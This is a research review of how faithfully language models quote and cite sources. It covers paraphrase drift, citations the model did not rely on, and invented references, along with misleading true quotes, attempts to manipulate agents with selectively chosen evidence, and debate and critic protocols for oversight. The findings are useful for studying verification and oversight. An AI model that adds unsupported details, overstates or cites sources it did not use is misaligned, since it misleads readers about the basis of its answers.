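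The researchers prompted the models to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short exact quote. They counted each sentence as one claim, even if it contained several atomic claims, and counted each quote only towards the nearest claim before it. The table shows results for nine of the models at each stage of the funnel, as percentages of all the claims each model made.

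| Model | Has a quote | Has an exact quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
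| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Eleven of the fourteen models gave an exact quote for more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models, and they scored lower partly because of where they put their quotes. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotes at the end of the answer, where they counted only towards the last claim. If a quote can count towards up to five preceding claims, the share of its claims with an exact quote rises from 36.3% to 63.2%.

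Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 gave exact quotes for almost the same share of their claims, but Opus 5's quotes fully supported its claims half as often. This comparison depends on the judge, which was again DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs (kappa 0.86) and the other on 89% (kappa 0.81), about as often as they agreed with each other (91%, kappa 0.85).

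The judge mostly erred by being too strict. Both people agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts in the sample, but they considered four or five of its 30 "partially supported" claims fully supported. If that rate held for both models, Claude Opus 5's 37.1% would rise to between 45% and 47% and GPT-5.4's 75.6% to about 79%, so the gap would narrow but remain large. Because the sample is small, even 30 correct verdicts out of 30 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

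The researchers also had GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 judge the same pairs, which changed the scores more than the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Of the Opus 5 claims with an exact quote, DeepSeek judged 37.8% fully supported, GPT-5-mini 38.9% and Grok 29.6%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.9%, 76.3% and 64.1%. In two further runs of the whole experiment, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the published 37.1% is the lowest of its three results. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5% in those runs.

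Opus 5 writes long sentences, which are harder to support because they make more points. The next table shows how often an exact quote fully supported its claim.

| Length of claim | Share of Opus 5's claims | Fully supported | Share of GPT-5.4's claims | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 17% | 59.3% | 37% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 31% | 42.6% | 34% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 52% | 28.1% | 29% | 72.1% |

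If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its claims would have had full support. Claim length therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the 39-point gap between the two models.

The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the rest of the difference. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of claim, yet Gemini's quotes fully supported nearly twice as many of its claims. Gemini evidently wrote sentences that stayed closer to the passages it quoted.

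These percentages also look worse than claim precision would because they count sentences instead of atomic claims. If the quote contains three of a sentence's four points, the sentence counts as a failure here, but claim precision would count three successes and one failure. The 37.1% is therefore not comparable with the precision scores of systems like VeriScore.

### How claims drift from their quotes

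Zhang and colleagues had the judge sort the shortfalls into four kinds of paraphrase drift. One is an addition, where the claim includes a point that isn't in the quote. The other three are overstatements, where the point is in the quote but the claim takes it further. The judge counted claims that did both as overstatements. The counts below cover all fourteen models together, which made 7,049 claims with an exact quote.

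| Kind of drift | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 2,725 | The claim gives a week for starting aspirin, and the quote gives none. |
| Inflated strength | 293 | The quote says doctors "may consider" a drug, and the claim says they should prescribe it. |
| Inflated scope | 115 | The quote is about patients with diabetes, and the claim is about all patients. |
| Association turned into cause | 12 | The quote links a diet with fewer strokes, and the claim says the diet prevents them. |

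The aspirin example is Claude Opus 5's advice on preventing preeclampsia, and the other three are illustrations. GLM-5.2 made a similar addition when it gave a dose range for each of two statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its quote named both drugs but contained no doses. The judge found only two claims in the experiment that contradicted their quotes.

Additions make up 87% of the shortfalls, but overstatements may be more dangerous. A reader who compares the aspirin claim with its quote can see that the quote doesn't give the starting week. A change from "may consider" to "should" alters the advice, and it is easier to miss because the subject, the drug and the numbers all match.

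Models with a higher rate of full support did not necessarily overstate less. The judge found overstatement in 8.4% of Opus 5's claims with an exact quote and 8.6% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's, although Gemini's quotes fully supported far more of its claims (67% against 38%). The rate of overstatement for GPT-5.4 was 4.6%. These rates are less certain than the support rates because the published human check covered only how much support a quote gave. When GPT-5-mini was the judge, the number of Opus 5 claims with inflated strength fell from 40 to 22.

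### Why partial support is not the same as error

A verdict of partial support means that a reader can't confirm the whole claim from the quote. The missing detail may still be true, and may even be in the next sentence of the source. For example, the starting week for aspirin could be correct medical advice that Claude Opus 5 took from the guideline but didn't quote.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test on the partly supported claims that contained an addition. DeepSeek V4 Flash was given the question, the claim and every guideline section that the answering model had read, and was asked to copy out passages that established the whole claim. A string search then confirmed that the passages were exact. DeepSeek recovered 316 of 345 such claims from Opus 5. Counting these as fully supported raises Opus 5's share of fully supported claims from 37.1%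 to 85.1%.

The result suggests that most of the additions came from the guidelines and that the models quoted too little. But 85.1% may be too high, because the same model found each passage and decided whether it was sufficient, and a model asked to find support may accept a weak match.

Of the 98 Opus 5 claims that still lacked full support, 54 were overstatements, which the recovery test didn't cover. Another 29 were additions for which the test found no adequate passage, 2 had quotes that supported no part of the claim, and 13 had no exact quote. If the recovery results are right, a reviewer with limited time would do better to look for overstatements than to track down every missing detail.

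In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) offer evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. They distinguish response failure, where the answer is wrong, from citation failure, where the answer is right but its citations are incomplete. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but doesn't cite the first document, its citations are incomplete.

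Their benchmark contains questions with known answers and known evidence, so a program can discard the wrong answers and measure how much of the necessary evidence the correct ones cite. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it almost every time. On questions that required two to four documents, its correct answers cited 87.0% of the necessary evidence. Most of the other 17 models cited much less and tended to give too few citations. The models cited documents rather than quoting them, but the same tendency would explain why models quote only one of the two passages that a claim needs.

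The missing quotes in the guideline test were partly caused by the original prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. Zhang and colleagues reran all fourteen models with a prompt that instead asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The table compares the results, again as percentages of all claims.

| Model | Fully supported, original prompt | Fully supported, stricter prompt | Fully supported or recovered, original prompt |
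|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3 | 78.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8 | 67.9 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.2 | 8.3 | 29.3 |

Quotes became about 27% longer, and among claims with an exact quote, the share that was fully supported rose by 11.3 points on average. Only GPT-4.1-mini ended up with a smaller share of fully supported claims overall, because it gave fewer quotes. Some of the apparent gains are due to chance, because the comparison uses only the first of the three original runs. Opus 5 gained about 13 points instead of 17 when compared with the average of all three.

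Changing one instruction takes almost no work, so it is an obvious first step. Based on the recovery figures, a second search for missing passages would probably help more, at least for models that already quote exactly. A system could run that search and attach the extra quotes before showing the answer, and a separate judge could check whether they are enough.

### Choosing quotes before writing or afterwards

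A recovery search looks for evidence after the model has written the answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) proposed the opposite order. The model first copies relevant passages from the documents, and the system discards any that a string search can't find there. The model then groups the passages, one group per planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group, whose passages serve as the sentence's citations.

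They compared this with the method from Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used an early Gemini model. In question answering, human raters found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences when the model chose quotes first and 87.6% with ALCE's method. The quotes did better despite being much shorter, averaging 48 tokens per sentence against 2,153 for ALCE's citations. In summaries of several articles, ALCE's method did better, with 89.3% of sentences fully supported against 79.9% when the model chose quotes first.

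Choosing quotes first therefore doesn't prevent a model from adding details that the quotes don't support. The raters found 109 sentences without full support, and about 42% of these had partial support. The details missing from the quotes were usually in the same source sentence as the quoted words or the one next to it. This probably happened because the model could still see the documents, with the chosen passages highlighted, while it wrote. A stricter system could show it only those passages, but the model might then misread a passage whose meaning depends on the surrounding text.

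*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with adding citations afterwards. Most of the systems ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The fairest comparison is between the two basic systems that search for sources. In the table, "correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against a list of the right citations, and "coverage" is the share of the right citations that appear in the answer.

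| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

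Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, but citations added during writing were more often correct on three. Two librarians also rated 100 answers for each combination of system and dataset. Citations supported every claim in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing, but 37% and 41%, respectively, contained a citation that was invented or outside the reference collection. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses and citing during writing where precision matters most.

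The evidence for that advice is weak. The paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet its figures for the two differ widely. On ALCE, adding citations after writing had 62.0% coverage but only 27.7% recall. Correctness there was 88.1% without a search for sources and 34.0% with one, although the paper concludes that searching helps most. The two conditions were probably not comparable. The results do suggest that a later pass finds citations that a model omits while writing, which fits the recovery test.

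### Testing whether a model relied on what it cites

Citations added afterwards can't show where an answer came from, because the answer existed before the search for evidence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They tested whether citations that a model writes along with its answer are any better, using Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

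For each of 1,444 real search questions, Command R+ received five short Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, and the answer cited two passages for the name "Carl Weathers". The researchers then added that name to the end of an unrelated passage, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and ran the question again with that passage included. Command R+ gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage, apparently just because it contained the name, since it had no information about the film.

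The researchers repeated this with three kinds of passage. They counted only cases where the answer still contained the original statement, which excluded 30% to 37% of the trials.

| Passage that received the extra words | Trials counted | Command R+ cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant to the question, but not cited before | 476 | 57% |
| Cited before for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

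The 57% is thus the worst of three results with altered passages, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test shows that a citation from the model is poor evidence that it used the cited passage, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model may have learned the actor's name from the two original passages and added a citation to the third because the name matched.

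One objection is that an altered passage might actually contain the answer. If a passage about *Rocky* ends with "Carl Weathers", a reader could reasonably guess he was in the film. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered passage and gave it only that passage. It reproduced its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given the passages it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most altered passages didn't contain the answer, but the low rate with the original passages suggests that the model's answers were unstable. The study also covered only one model, which is now old.

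Requiring exact quotes would expose many of these bad citations. The words "Carl Weathers" occur in the altered passage about Nixon, so they would pass a verbatim check, but a judge checking for support would reject them as evidence that he played Apollo Creed. Only quotes that establish the claim would pass both checks, though the model may have found them after settling on its answer. This can happen even when a system chooses quotes first, because the model may pick passages that agree with what it remembers.

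Detecting this would require changing the source. If someone changed 1931 to 1941 in the chatbot's copy of the council's report, a chatbot that relied on the report would give 1941 as the opening year. Wallat and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind but didn't test it. A chatbot that still answered 1931 might have switched to another document or to its memory, and Wallat and colleagues argue that current methods can't reveal enough of its internal process to tell whether it did.

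## Tests with true statements and quotes that mislead

A quote can be exact, and enough to establish its claim, yet leave the reader with a false belief. Suppose the Eldry council's report contains this passage:

> In 2016, engineers found the Eldry footbridge safe for crowds of up to 200 people. In 2019, they found that it was not.

Someone planning a charity run asks a chatbot whether the Eldry footbridge can hold a crowd. The chatbot replies, "Engineers found the Eldry footbridge safe for crowds", and quotes the same words from the report. The quote passes the verbatim check and establishes the claim, because engineers did once reach that conclusion. But it leaves out the date, the limit of 200 people and the later finding that the bridge was unsafe, so the organiser may send 500 runners across it.

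### Four forms of misleading true quote

The forms differ in where a checker would have to look for the correction.

| Form | Example | Where the correction is |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | The chatbot quotes the 2016 finding without its date, its limit or the finding that replaced it. | In the same passage |
| Selective choice among sources | Three inspection reports call the bridge unsafe and one consultant's letter calls it sound. The chatbot quotes the letter. | In other documents |
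| Misleading order | The chatbot quotes "The council halved the maintenance budget" and then "Inspectors found rust in the north main cable". The budget cut came a year after the inspection. | In the dates of the events |
| Unreliable source quoted accurately | A tour company's leaflet says the bridge can hold 1,000 people, and the chatbot quotes it. | In better sources, if there are any |

Fact-checkers have long used the term "half-truth" for statements that mislead by omitting context. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023", which omits that the government will supply the gadgets, so nobody has to buy one. The paper's definition requires the speaker to leave out the detail on purpose. A chatbot can mislead in the same way by accident, for instance when its search tool returns only the first sentence of a passage.

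A judge who sees only the claim and the quote is unlikely to notice any of this. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw a message and some context could often work out what readers would infer from it and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or outside evidence.

### True events in a misleading order

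Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a test that uses summaries with events in a misleading order. It has 1,303 source texts, about half from books and half from television scripts, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary in the order they happened. A program shuffled each list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time as if each had followed the last.

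In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The reordered version describes only real events, but it shifts the blame to Amy by putting the outing first, as if that had provoked the violence.

The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, set by the share of event pairs that are out of order. For ten events, which form 45 pairs, 36 to 40 pairs are reversed at the easiest level and three to six at the hardest. Two people checked 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

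The table gives each system's AUC-ROC, the percentage chance that it scores a true summary above a false one. Random guessing gives 50.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore (sentence by sentence) | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (whole text) | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
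| GPT-4o-mini (whole text) | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as one would expect from a method that checks each event alone. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored almost 14 points higher when it read the text whole. The false summaries do contain falsehoods, though, because they falsely present one event as following another. If a splitter wrote "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John", the judge could reject that claim. The failure comes from splitters that drop the order of events, which is one way splitting can lose meaning.

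DoveScore, Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own method, puts the order back. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. A model checks every fact against the source, then sorts the correct events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the summary does. The score is

DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

where S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, α is the share of all facts that are events, and S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs whose order differs between the two lists.

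On average, DoveScore scores 14.8 points higher than FActScore but only about one point higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. At the hardest level, it does slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. The check on order therefore recovers what splitting lost but adds little more.

The formula may explain part of the weakness at the hardest level. If a summary consists of ten true events and swaps two neighbouring ones, S_EO is 44/45 and the score falls from 1 to 0.978. If one of the ten events is invented instead, the score falls to 0.90. A swap that turns the victim into the culprit therefore lowers the score about a fifth as much as one invented event, and a single mistake by the sorting model would hide the drop.

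### Selected evidence and newer models

Each of MontageLie's judge models was small or is now old. Two studies from November 2026 tested related tricks, in which someone chooses which true evidence to present as well as how to arrange it.

*VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that can read images on 544 false claims about events in real videos. For each claim, an automated system chose and ordered authentic frames, with accurate captions, to suggest that the claim was true. The six proprietary models, all versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, accepted the false claim 61.9% of the time on average. Another model audited the images and captions, and counting only the false acceptances that passed this audit lowers the figure to 56.9%.

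With frames sampled from the whole video, the same six models accepted 7.6% of the false claims when the frames were in order and 7.9% when they were shuffled at random. Random shuffling therefore made almost no difference. The harm came from deliberately choosing and arranging frames, which suggests that a check on order alone, like DoveScore's, would miss much of the problem.

In the text version of their experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed fourteen models sets of short, truthful posts about six news events. Each set hinted at a rumour without establishing it. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, a post gave a count of 13 people, others reported hostages in a café, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

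Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When five runs of a model voted, the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. An additional judge, which saw the posts and all five reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five runs had made the same inference from the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

A stricter question did help. A separate model labelled each post by whether the post, if accurate, would establish the claim by itself. A support judge answers a similar question about a quote. Giving four models these labels raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This is encouraging for the claim-and-quote method, provided that the splitter also lists the conclusion readers will draw ("There are 13 hostages") and that this conclusion needs a quote too.

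Requiring one sufficient quote blocks the bad inferences, but it also rejects many sound ones that need two posts read together. The labelling model found a sufficient post for 6.3% of the rumours and for only 38.8% of the claims that were not rumours.

### Supported by the quote and still false

An unreliable source poses a different problem, because its quote may fully support a false claim. In 2022, Menick and colleagues measured how much being supported can differ from being true by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a dataset whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Raters first judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it. In a second test, raters saw the same answers without quotes and compared them with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

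GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported 59.3% of the time, but true only 22.4% of the time, so at least 37% of them were supported but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

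The raters were partly to blame. They were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, and their comments suggest they did know. A stricter judge would reject the Red Bull answer because a slogan isn't evidence of what a drink does.

A deeper cause, according to Menick and colleagues, is that a true answer may have nothing to quote. For example, it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite could use a correction where someone had written one. It correctly answered that humans use all of their brain, and quoted an article debunking the idea that they use only 10%. Requiring a quote for every claim therefore favours whatever people have written down.

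Requiring quotes didn't make true and informative answers much more common, either. GopherCite gave them 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Gopher, the underlying model, without quotes. These questions are deliberately difficult and the model is old, so the gap between how often answers were supported and how often they were true is weak evidence about current systems. A list of trusted sources would help, but Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no list covers every subject.

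### An opponent who can quote what was left out

Menick and colleagues suggested countering misleading quotes with a second AI system that looks for evidence against the claim. In the footbridge example, it would only need to quote "In 2019, they found that it was not." The idea comes from debate, a proposal in AI safety research in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less informed judge.

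In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Software marked a quote as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes. This setup used the verbatim check without a support judge, since the debaters themselves argued about what the quotes showed.

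For comparison, some judges heard a single adviser, who also had the quote tool and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters, the advisers and the model judge were all GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser with verified quotes | 54% | 78% |
| Two opponents with verified quotes | 76% | 88% |
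| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

The second row is the most direct evidence on true quotes that mislead. When only one side chose exact quotes to show the model judge, the judge was barely more accurate than a coin toss. Adding an opponent with the same quote tool raised accuracy by 22 points for the model judge and 10 for the human judges.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. As the speakers became more persuasive, judges became more accurate when two debaters opposed each other, but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. A chatbot optimised to convince readers, with only a verbatim check on its quotes, is like the single adviser.

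In another variation, the model judge did best when the speakers could give only quotes and worst when they could give only arguments. Free argument evidently helped the side that was wrong. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. An opponent can correct a misleading quote only if it finds the passage that shows why the quote misleads.

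Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models, most of them weaker, served as judges. In three of the tasks, the judge could not see the article but had a similar tool for checking quotes. On these three, judges did better with debate than with the single adviser, and all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help.

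In one variation, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, the adviser chose which answer to defend. On the hidden-article tasks, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges usually agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong answers, but also made them doubt some right ones. Because the adviser was right so often, judges were more accurate overall on these tasks without the opponent. An opponent is most useful when accepting a false answer does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

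### When the judge can read the source

The main objection to these results is that debate solved a problem the experimenters had created by hiding the text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge did best when it read the article. On tasks with no hidden text, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) note that in earlier work the advantage also shrank when judges could see the passage. They infer that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

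This objection is weaker than it seems for misleading quotes, because the judge's problem is missing evidence. If the source is one short report, it makes sense to give the judge the report. An opponent is more useful when the correction could be in any of a thousand documents. The 2024 experiments did not test that case, since each debate was about a single text.

Elasky and colleagues studied whether a critic helps a judge that can see everything. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. There were no quotes to verify. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In the other two, it made no difference.

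The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested its objections instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Because there were only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that quotes could be checked with little computation, using one answer, one objection with its own quote, and one verdict.

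Debate may help human judges more than model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Human judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser did not improve their accuracy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters had no verified quotes, which may partly explain why people's accuracy was lower than the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, though the questions and judges also differed.

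### Showing more text and searching for contrary evidence

A simpler remedy for omitted context is to show the judge the text around the quote. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot in them and flagged the answer.

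On LLM-AggreFact, the collection of labelled claims assembled to test MiniCheck, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The cheapest judge with the source was more accurate than the most expensive one without it. These figures compare a full source with no source, so they don't show how much a judge gains from seeing the sentences around a quote it already has.

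The judge may not need much text. Kumar and colleagues found that using only the 11% of a source most relevant to the claims caught 98% as many errors as using the whole source. Selecting text this way gives the judge less to process, but it risks omitting context, because a qualification need not resemble the claim. The sentence that corrects the footbridge quote, "In 2019, they found that it was not", shares only the word "found" with it, so a search for similar wording could easily miss it. Showing the judge a fixed number of sentences before and after the quote avoids this. A good test would resemble *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark that pairs misleading news previews with the full articles.

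Reading the sentences around a quote cannot correct for sources that were chosen selectively. The checker has to search for evidence against the claim, for example by looking up "Eldry footbridge unsafe" as well as the claim's own words. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a related method for news, which compares an article with other reports from the same time and has a model write out the omitted fact.

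Once contrary evidence is found, the judge must also take it into account. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), Xu gave four models claims that had evidence both for and against them. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, demonstrated it three times and forbade choosing a side in such cases. On 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, the models still chose a side between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time.

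One of the claims was "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models labeled the evidence "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Some readers would call that verdict reasonable, and Xu relied on the dataset's labels without completing an independent check of them, so the true error rate is uncertain.

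Asking a model separately whether the evidence conflicts might catch many of these cases. When Xu asked two of the models afresh whether the evidence was materially two-sided, they answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had chosen a side, and for less than 12% of the claims on which choosing a side was correct. The models could often detect the conflict when asked, but their verdicts had not reflected it. A checker could therefore ask about conflict first and show the reader both quotes whenever the answer is yes.

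A search for evidence against a claim can also support the claim when no quote could establish it. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Proving this would require quotes covering every president's occupations, but a single counterexample would refute it. If a determined search finds none, the claim becomes more credible, but only to the extent that the searched collection would have contained a counterexample if one existed.

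## Audits of citations and quotes in systems people use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the texts the models worked from. Commercial assistants find their own sources on the open web, and auditors test them by checking their answers against the cited pages. By 2026, the links nearly always worked and led to pages on the right subject, but the pages often didn't support the details in the answers.

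### Four answer engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four products that answered questions in prose with numbered citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam and newly posted Reddit questions. Human annotators then read the cited pages.

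On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because a sentence with no citation counts as unsupported, and the annotators wanted a source for nearly every sentence, even "The Pope is Catholic". The second figure includes citations that each support only part of a sentence but together support all of it. If a sentence names two health benefits of cycling and cites one page for each, both citations count as supporting it.

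Many of the bad citations pointed to sources that were closely related to the claim but did not support it. One answer said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, and cited a NASA page. That page instead reported the telescope's first confirmation that an exoplanet exists.

Answers people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. The audit covered only four products, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. The products have also changed so much since early 2023 that the figures are useful only as a baseline.

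### Real sources, invented details

Later audits also found that working links did not always support the statements they were cited for. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models could retrieve documents. The paper adds that a source can support a statement and still be inadequate for a patient, for instance because it is out of date or describes a different population.

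Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *HALLUHARD*. They asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and required citations for factual claims. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every subject except programming, an automatic judge then looked for each cited work and read the most relevant parts of its text, even if the work was a PDF.

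A claim failed on its reference if the judge couldn't confirm the cited work, and on its content if the work didn't say what the answer attributed to it. One answer stated that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but it says the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

The table gives the failure rates on the questions about research papers.

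| Model | Web search | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported details. GPT-5.2 may have done worse than Claude partly because it retrieved more research papers, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may have been describing papers it had seen only in summary.

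Search did not help everywhere. On legal questions, 33.5% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims failed at least one of the two tests without search, and 35.6% did with it.

### Fourteen models with a research agent

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested fourteen models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. A program extracted each cited sentence, fetched the cited page and recorded whether the link worked. An automatic judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows eight of the models.

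| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
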